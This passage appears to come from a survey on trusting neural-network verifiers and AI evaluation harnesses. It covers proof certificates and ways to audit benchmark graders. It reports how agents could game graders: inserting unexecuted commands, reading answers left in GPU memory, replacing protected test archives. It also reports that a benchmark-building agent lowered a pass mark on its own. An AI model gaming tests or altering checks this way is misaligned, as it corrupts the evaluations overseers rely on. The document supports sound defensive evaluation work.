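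The proof tree has three leaves for the small network worked by hand earlier, where x₁ is between 2 and 3, x₂ is between −1 and 1, and the output has to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The two ReLUs have inputs b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₁ and f₂, where f₂ is the network's output.

| Case | Equation from the multipliers | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive, so b₁ ≤ 0 | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
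| First active, second inactive, so f₂ = 0 | None needed | The output has to be at least 0.25 |
| Both active, so b₂ ≥ 0 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

The equation in the last row comes from three equations that describe the network: x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, b₁ − f₁ = 0 and −2f₁ − b₂ = 0. Multiplying them by −2, −2 and 1 and adding the results makes b₁ and f₁ cancel.

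The checker first confirms that the tree starts from the right constraints. At each fork, it checks that the two children are the two cases of a ReLU in the network, so it rejects a proof if the verifier has dropped a branch. At each leaf, it uses multiplication and addition to check for the contradiction.

Marabou can record the multipliers with little extra work because it solves linear constraints with the simplex algorithm, which adds multiples of equations to each other. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, often thousands of times. Storing a separate proof of each narrowing would use too much memory, and many of these steps play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower limit and one to justify its upper limit, and updates them when a limit changes.

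Some limits follow from how ReLUs behave and can't be proved by summing linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 1, its output is also at most 1. The certificate records such a step as a lemma containing the new limit, the rule that justifies it, and the multipliers that prove the old limit. The checker recomputes the old limit, confirms that the rule is on a fixed list, and then lets later steps use the new limit. The list is part of the trusted computing base, because a wrong rule would make the checker accept false proofs.

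### When a leaf fails

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The proof trees for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original verification. But the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown would probably exceed 5.7% for someone who normally uses the full tool.

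The check failed at 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. But a single failed leaf invalidates a certificate, and these failures affected 16 of the 113 queries (14%).

A leaf can fail either because the verifier wrongly closed a branch that contains a counterexample, or because the branch is impossible but rounding errors made the multipliers wrong. To find out which had happened, Isac and colleagues gave each of the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic. It proved every one impossible in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right and only the certificates were faulty.

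Solvers like cvc5 are far too slow to verify a whole network, but a leaf is a much simpler problem. Using a solver on a leaf adds the solver to the trusted computing base, unless it also supplies a proof that can replace the faulty leaf.

### Proving the checker correct

Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It therefore shares a weakness with the verifier it is supposed to check. The checker accepts a leaf if a certain sum is below zero, and rounding could make it accept one whose true sum is zero or slightly positive. No one had proved the C++ code correct either.

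Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, began to rewrite the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The program they prove correct is therefore also the program they run. Imandra uses exact arithmetic, so the checker has no rounding errors. The first version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu, but it finished each example in under 40 minutes. At that point, the team had proved only some supporting facts from linear algebra.

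The finished version, which the team presents in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, has a complete proof of soundness. If the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. The argument has three steps:

1. A valid Farkas certificate rules out a solution. Any solution would make the weighted sum of the constraints zero or more, but the certificate shows that the same sum is negative.
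2. The two sides of a split cover every possibility, so any solution to the parent's constraints also satisfies those of at least one child.
3. If neither child has a solution, the parent has none either. Applying this from the leaves upward reaches the root.

The proof needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The other half, that suitable multipliers always exist, matters for finding certificates but not for checking them.

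Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on certificates for two small networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that steers a robot.

| | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to verify | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

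Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as the verification itself, and several hundred to several thousand times as long as the C++ checker. Exact arithmetic explains part of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues also stored the constraints as simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, and they expect better data structures to help.

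The test left out 50 certificates because they were larger than 5 MB. It also ran without the ReLU lemmas, a technique that can shorten Marabou's search.

### What the Imandra proof leaves out

Anyone who relies on the new checker still has to trust Imandra, the compiler and the hardware. Imandra plays the same role here as Lean's kernel does in mathematics.

A larger gap is that the checker gets its constraints from Marabou. The soundness theorem is about the equations, limits and ReLUs at the root of the tree. Marabou's code reads the network, translates it into equations and simplifies them before it starts to record a proof. If this code misreads a layer, the checker will confirm a valid proof about a different network. Marabou also settles some queries during the simplification, and these have no certificate.

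A certificate can also connect a verifier to the rest of a safety argument. In Komendantskaya's example of the two cars, a verifier proves how the network brakes, and a theorem prover shows that this braking prevents a collision. Vehicle, a language for stating such properties, already links Marabou to the proof assistant Agda. Without a certificate, the final proof has to take Marabou's result as an assumption.

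### Recording only the case splits

Marabou's certificates rely on its simplex solver, but many of the fastest verifiers use bound propagation. Duong and colleagues therefore designed APTP, a simpler format that any verifier can write if it splits on ReLUs. It records which cases the verifier considered, but not the reasoning that closed them.

One of their examples has four ReLUs, which gives 16 combinations of active and inactive. The proof covers them with four leaves. The first leaf fixes only the fourth ReLU, as inactive, so it covers eight combinations. The others cover four, two and two.

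The checker reads the network file and writes out the constraints for each leaf itself. It then uses Gurobi to check whether they have a solution. If Gurobi finds one at any leaf, the checker does not certify the proof. Most ReLUs may still be undecided at a leaf, as in the first leaf of the example, so Gurobi has to search through the remaining cases.

Duong and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write these proofs. They tested the adapted verifiers on 16 networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. Each network had 25 robustness properties that a verifier had already proved. There was a total limit of 1,000 seconds for verifying a property, writing the proof and checking it.

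| Type of network | NeuralSAT with the new checker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (200 properties) | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional (200 properties) | 177 | 1 |
| Total | 363 (91%) | 70 (18%) |

These figures compare complete pipelines, so they don't show that Marabou's checker is slow. Most of the gap probably comes from Marabou's slower verification, since the C++ checker needed so little time in the Imandra experiments.

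The new checker certified 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs it received, depending on the verifier and its settings. Duong and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to leaves that were too hard for Gurobi to finish. Those verdicts remain unchecked, but this does not suggest that they were wrong.

The size of a proof is a poor predictor of how long it takes to check, because a proof with few leaves can leave more work for the checker at each leaf. With the best settings, NeuralSAT's proofs had a median of 36 leaves and α,β-CROWN's had 180. But the median leaf from NeuralSAT left 545 ReLUs undecided, compared with 179 for α,β-CROWN.

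### An 800-line checker and a commercial solver

The checker has about 800 lines of Python, 200 of which only make it faster. That is down from 20,000, but the count leaves out Gurobi, which does most of the reasoning. A checker that relies on it might accept the same false proofs that Zombori and colleagues got from Gurobi.

Duong and colleagues reply that proof checkers normally assume a few outside tools are correct, and suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. This would help with ordinary bugs in one solver but would protect less well against rounding attacks, since all three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tested made the same mistake.

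The constraints also include upper and lower limits on each undecided ReLU's input. If a limit is too tight, the constraints exclude values the network can produce, so the code that calculates the limits must also be correct.

The researchers give a pen-and-paper argument that their algorithm is sound and complete, provided the solver is correct. They checked the Python code with CrossHair, which explores the paths a program can take, but only up to a certain depth. The Imandra checker has a much stronger guarantee because it needs no solver and has a complete proof. However, its largest test network had 137 ReLUs, while the Gurobi-based checker handled networks with thousands of neurons.

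A future checker could combine the two designs by requiring Farkas multipliers at every leaf and checking them exactly. The verifier would then have to split further or supply lemmas for the undecided ReLUs, which would make the certificates much larger.

### Making certificates smaller

The size of proofs in Marabou's format is already a problem. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that large proofs use a lot of memory, and that verifiers have to switch off any optimization that cannot yet produce a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shrink the proofs.

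Elboher and colleagues propose to shrink the network first. Abstraction merges neurons to create a smaller network whose possible outputs include all of the original's, so if the smaller network is safe, the original is too. In one of their examples, two hidden neurons always return 0 and a third returns a value between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights into the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network replaces all three neurons with an unknown constant from that range.

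The certificate then consists of an ordinary Marabou proof about the smaller network and a proof that each merge was legitimate. The checker can confirm each merge by recalculating the range, regardless of why the verifier chose those neurons.

Merging too many neurons makes the range so wide that the smaller network appears unsafe even though the original is safe. The verifier then has to undo some merges and try again. The method produces a proof only after an attempt succeeds, which avoids wasting effort on failed ones. The 2025 paper describes the design without an implementation, so there are no measurements yet of how much smaller the certificates would be.

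Certificates could also speed up verification. The multipliers at a leaf show which constraints caused the contradiction, and Isac and colleagues suggest using this information to skip other branches with the same conflict. Developers would then have a reason to record proofs even if no user asked for them.

### Verifiers that are themselves proved correct

Proving a whole verifier correct would make certificates unnecessary. This is out of reach for a tool like α,β-CROWN but feasible for one with a very simple method, such as the exact certifier that Murray and two colleagues published in 2025. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what the code must do and an automatic prover checks that it does.

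Its comparison of each margin with L × ε has no branches to track and no search that could miss a case. But the Lipschitz constant L has to bound the network's steepest behavior anywhere, so the method works well only for networks trained to keep L small. An exact solver can prove many properties that this comparison cannot.

The user also has to trust Dafny and the prover behind it. IronFleet, a distributed system also written in Dafny, had a build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed.

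### Which known faults a certificate would catch

The faults that researchers have found in verifiers make it possible to estimate how much protection each kind of certificate would give.

| Fault | Marabou certificate with the Imandra checker | APTP proof with the Gurobi-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier drops a branch | Rejected | Rejected |
| Rounding in the solver hides a backdoor | Rejected | Possibly accepted |
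| The verifier misreads a pooling layer | Accepted, if the equations contain the mistake | Rejected, if the checker reads the layer correctly |
| False proofs about tanh networks and vision transformers | No certificate available | No certificate available |
| The deployed network rounds differently | Accepted | Accepted |

The fourth row covers all 29 false proofs that Zhou and colleagues obtained from the 2023 version of Marabou. Both certificate formats work only with activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU, because only these divide into a finite number of linear cases. Isac and colleagues left curved functions such as tanh for future work. The Gurobi-based checker also does not yet support residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, although Duong and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding them.

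Other verifiers give probabilistic guarantees, and Komendantskaya expects their certificates to need much more mathematics. A checker for them would have to rely on formal libraries of probability theory, whereas Marabou's checker needs little more than multiplication and addition.

Murray's counterexamples to his own exact certifier show that even a perfect checker would not help with the last row. A certificate could cover the deployed network if its constraints included a proven limit on the rounding error at each neuron. The ranges that Elboher and colleagues use for merged neurons could in principle include this limit, but it would have to be correct for the machine that runs the network.

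Requiring evidence for UNSAT verdicts is still a long-term goal for the annual verification competition, and Marabou is not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. But Duong and colleagues have adapted the tools that came first and fourth that year, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, to write proofs. The competition could therefore start by asking for certificates on its simpler ReLU benchmarks, though it could not yet require them for every benchmark because no certificate format covers the vision transformers.

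## What reduces the trust placed in evaluation code?

A verifier can produce a certificate that a small program can check, but an evaluation has nothing comparable. If a harness reports that a model passed 45% of its tasks, no short calculation can confirm that the tasks were solvable or that the grader judged the answers correctly. Evaluators can instead test the harness by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong.

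### A solution that must pass and an agent that must fail

A reference solution is an answer known to be right, so the grader should accept it. Running it exposes tasks that nobody could pass because a file is missing, a website is gone or the grader is broken. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports several tasks whose graders rejected the reference solutions because the grading code called another service under the wrong condition.

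However, the check covers only one right answer. The SWE-bench task about type hints would pass it, because the function name that the tests require comes from the project developers' own patch. The solution must also do the work the task requires. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for task writers, warns against hardcoded solutions, such as a solution to an encryption task with the key written into it. That solution would pass even if no agent could find the key.

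One way to test a grader is to run an agent that does nothing, which the grader should reject. This test exposes the airline tasks in τ-bench that reward doing nothing. Running an agent that answers at random shows what score to expect from luck alone, which is 25% on questions with four options.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes another trivial agent that exposes a different fault. The agent tried to book whatever anyone requested, and it scored 100% in a setup where a software gate blocked every booking that broke the rules. The score in that setup mostly measured the gate rather than the agent.

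### A 50-task example

Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks and runs both the reference solution and a do-nothing agent on each. These 100 runs are cheap because they need no AI model, unless the grader uses one. The results might look like this:

| Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | Tasks | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 40 | The grader can tell these two answers apart, so the task may be sound |
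| Fails | Fails | 6 | The environment, the solution or the grader is broken, so a model's failure means little |
| Passes | Passes | 3 | The grader gives credit for doing nothing, so a model's pass means little |
| Fails | Passes | 1 | The grader's condition may be reversed, or the solution may undo something the grader looks for |

If the right response is a refusal, as in those τ-bench tasks, the evaluator has to make the grader check for it explicitly.

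Suppose a model passes 20 of the 40 tasks in the first row, all 3 in the third row and none of the others. Its official score is 23/50, or 46%. If the evaluator repaired the ten faulty tasks and ran them again, the score could be anywhere from 20/50 (40%) to 30/50 (60%). A company that adds safeguards at 50% would not know whether the model had reached that threshold.

Dropping the ten tasks gives 20/40, or 50%, but this assumes the model would do equally well on the dropped ones. Faulty tasks may be harder than average. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were in the hardest category.

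The 40 remaining tasks could still have bad graders, because doing nothing is the easiest wrong answer to reject. The evaluator could add one plausible but wrong answer for each task. If the graders reject all 40, the false-pass rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence, but only for mistakes like those the evaluator thought of.

### Near misses and alternative solutions

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) turns these checks into a rule for tasks on a desktop computer. Let e be the grader, which gives a score to the final state of the computer. Let s₀ be the untouched state, s⁺ a successful one, and s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on states that are wrong in some deliberate way. The system that builds the tasks keeps one only if

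e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, and e(sₖ⁻) < 1 for every k.

If a grader fails, the system rewrites it and retests it on newly generated states, so a repair that only handles the old examples is likely to fail. The system discards the task after two failed repairs.

The graders in *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks, also have to accept valid solutions that take a different permitted route, which covers some of the right answers that a single reference solution leaves out. They have to reject wrong answers that each break one requirement. For example, an agent that lets a reserve fall too low has to fail even if later transactions restore the balance.

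### CVE-Bench before and after

Zhu and colleagues tried their checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, while it was still in development, and found two faults in how it scored attacks.

An attacker can read a database indirectly by telling it to pause if a guess is right, then timing the reply. Before it was fixed, the grader for this attack only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

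Another attack tricks a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader counted any contact with that server as a success, but agents could reach it directly because they were on the same network. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept succeeding at this attack in trial runs. After they blocked direct requests, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

Testing with an agent that does nothing would have caught neither fault, because such an agent sends no queries and contacts no servers. Testing with a near miss, such as a query containing a pause command that never runs, would have caught the first.

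### Deliberately broken graders

Benchmark Factory, Shahidi and colleagues' system at Meta, builds coding benchmarks from past changes to the company's software. It accepts a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least 5 percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. The researchers broke the setup in several ways to test whether these two checks would detect the faults.

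| What they broke | Pass rates | Check that rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Used only trivial code changes as tasks | 91–95% | Both |
| Shuffled the reference answers between tasks | 0% | Both |
| Graded the agent's own account of its work, never the code | 90–96% | Pass-rate range only |
| Graded without a reference answer | 90–100% | Pass-rate range only |
| Scored by length alone | 54–65% | Model order only |
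| Lowered the pass mark to 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Pass-rate range only |

The checks rejected all six, but the third row is worrying. That row's grader never saw any code, yet it ranked the models correctly because better models also wrote more convincing accounts. Only the upper limit on pass rates caught it, and it would have been accepted if the pass mark had been exactly 94 out of 100.

The checks would also have rejected the real grader. In this 52-task test, it ranked every pair of models correctly, but the gap reached 5 points in only three of the five pairs. The real grader passed a looser rule prepared in advance, and the broken ones still failed it. The original checks can therefore reject a good benchmark when the sample is small.

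Testing the grader directly gave clearer evidence. On 142 tasks, it accepted every patch that Meta's engineers had used. It rejected every patch that only added a comment, belonged to another task or consisted of padding. Patches with only half of the changed files passed 8% to 28% of the time. Some of those halves may have contained every necessary change, but the result suggests the grader sometimes accepts incomplete work.

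### Keeping the grader out of reach

None of these checks involves an agent that tries to cheat. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where Zhu and colleagues report that an agent's program could read them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could replace the contents without the password. The remedy is to keep the grading code and the answers on a machine or in an environment that the tested system cannot reach.

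Isolation is hard to add later. Wang and colleagues, who built the auditing tool BenchJack, had a coding agent patch the flaws it found. The original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already had better designs, and up to three rounds of patching brought their shares below 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld the share fell to zero, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits. The benchmarks that were harder to repair had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

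Isolation does nothing about honest mistakes. A weak test accepts the same wrong answers wherever it runs.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show why a system passed or failed. *Good Benchmarks* recommends asking whether each failed task was hard or unfair, and treats the same wrong answer from several agents as a warning sign. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from safety tests. The researchers found refusals and faulty tool use, both of which can hide an ability.

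Transcripts also reveal passes that a system did not earn. NIST, the US standards agency, found four such passes on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. GPT-5 had found a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. NIST uses several AI models to review each transcript and combines their scores and confidence ratings. The reviews became more reliable when the reviewing models also received the intended solution.

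This method depends on what the system writes down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Repeated runs, second graders and saved logs

Repeating a run exposes unstable grading. In two further benchmarks at Meta, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. But differences between repeated runs explained almost none of the variation in scores, while differences between tasks explained 65% to 73% and the choice of grader explained 11% to 24%.

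A second grader can expose mistakes that the first one makes every time. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the grader, the agents kept the same ranking but scored about 11.5 points higher. A difference that large could easily decide whether a model is above a danger threshold. The comparison does not show which grader was right.

Two language models may also make the same mistakes, as separately written programs do. A different kind of grader, such as a test suite that runs the code, is less likely to share them. In one case at Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as good as Opus 4.6 according to three graders and a check that ran the code. The researchers had expected Opus 4.6 to rank higher, so they corrected their expected order and did not change the benchmark.

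Saved logs let other people apply a new grader without running the models again. Yu and colleagues could rescore old SWE-bench results because the agents' patches still existed. Shahidi and colleagues had not stored their models' outputs, so they had to rerun the models before testing their broken graders. The International Network recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, the judge's logs and the exact version of the evaluation code.

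If evaluators publish everything, tasks and answers can end up in training data. They can avoid this by giving the logs to outside reviewers privately. Logs are little help if the environment was broken, because the model never had a fair attempt that reviewers could rescore.

### How accurate are automated audits?

AI agents can look for faults in far more tasks than people can. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was highest, at 42.2%, for benchmarks on safety and alignment.

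Most of these reports are unconfirmed, but researchers have compared several samples with human judgments. In the table, "confirmed" means that the audit identified the same fault as the human reviewers. For the audits by Buchanan and colleagues, it means that the audit flagged a task the reviewers considered faulty.

| Audit | Compared with | Reports confirmed | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
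| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Human review of 56 major reports | 73% | – |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Human review of 25 major reports | 92% | – |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The maintainers' repairs | 58% | 14 of 21 |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The maintainers' repairs | 57% | 71% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Harbor-Index | Human review of all 34 tasks | 12 of 14 | – |

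Counting partly correct reports raises the first figure from 73% to 91%. The 57% and 58% rates are probably too low, because the maintainers did not repair every fault. But Buchanan and colleagues' tool had helped produce the repairs, so its 71% is not an independent result.

Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks, is a better test because people also reviewed the tasks that the tool had not flagged. They found a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers. They also found two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

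### What repairs change

Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The old graders had often rejected correct answers to these five. Other repairs made graders stricter and lowered scores.

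Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed suspect tasks instead of repairing them. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These gains are weaker evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing difficult but sound tasks would also raise the average.

Even after a benchmark is repaired, its scores can depend on choices such as the time limit. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time.

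### Why a clean audit is not a certificate

These auditors are themselves AI models that nobody has verified. This matters more for the faults they miss than for the ones they report, because a report points to a particular file that a person can check. Buchanan and colleagues let their tool propose repairs but leave the decision to the maintainers.

A clean audit result, like an UNSAT verdict without a certificate, comes with no proof that it is correct. If 15 of 50 tasks are faulty and the auditor finds two-thirds of them, about the rate on Terminal-Bench, removing those ten still leaves 5 faulty tasks among the remaining 40. A second auditor may not help much. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex largely agreed on which Terminal-Bench tasks had which faults (κ = 0.80), but they could be wrong about the same tasks.

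### Checks that become targets

Another objection is that people who know the checks in advance can build a benchmark that passes them without measuring the right thing. This happened by accident at Meta. One model scored 0% because its name in the settings was invalid. The AI agent building the benchmark treated the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The system accepted the result, which the researchers later withdrew.

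They now freeze the grader, allow changes to the pass mark only as a last resort and have a person review every acceptance. They also tested the finished benchmarks on models that had not helped build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, the order they expected. This is good evidence that the benchmarks can rank models, but the grader that relied on the agents' own accounts could rank them too. For a safety threshold, tests with known wrong answers are more informative, especially if the evaluator keeps some of them secret from whoever builds the grader.

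### Reviews that expire

Human review before release has not been enough either, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted audits and attempts to exploit it before release. Within months, it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks.

Of the 28 tasks that needed repair, 12 had broken after release because software packages, websites or other outside services had changed. Regularly rerunning the reference solution catches most such changes without human judgment. It does not catch a grader that rejects a new kind of valid solution, and such rejections become more likely as models improve. Dong and colleagues recommend versioning the tasks, environments and graders together, so that readers can tell which combination produced a score.

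### What official guidance requires

Official documents mostly recommend these practices or state a general goal. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a requirement. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was supposed to measure and not a flaw in the test. Reference solutions and do-nothing agents help to show internal validity.

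The Network's guidance recommends reading transcripts, running several trials, checking AI judges against human labels and isolating the test environment. It does not cover agent evaluations in detail and refers readers to other documents, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

In January 2026, the US agency NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risks calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it does not define what would be sufficient.

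Some projects routinely run such checks voluntarily. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, for example, include the audit in their review of new tasks. But a company could follow the International Network's guidance in full without running a do-nothing agent.
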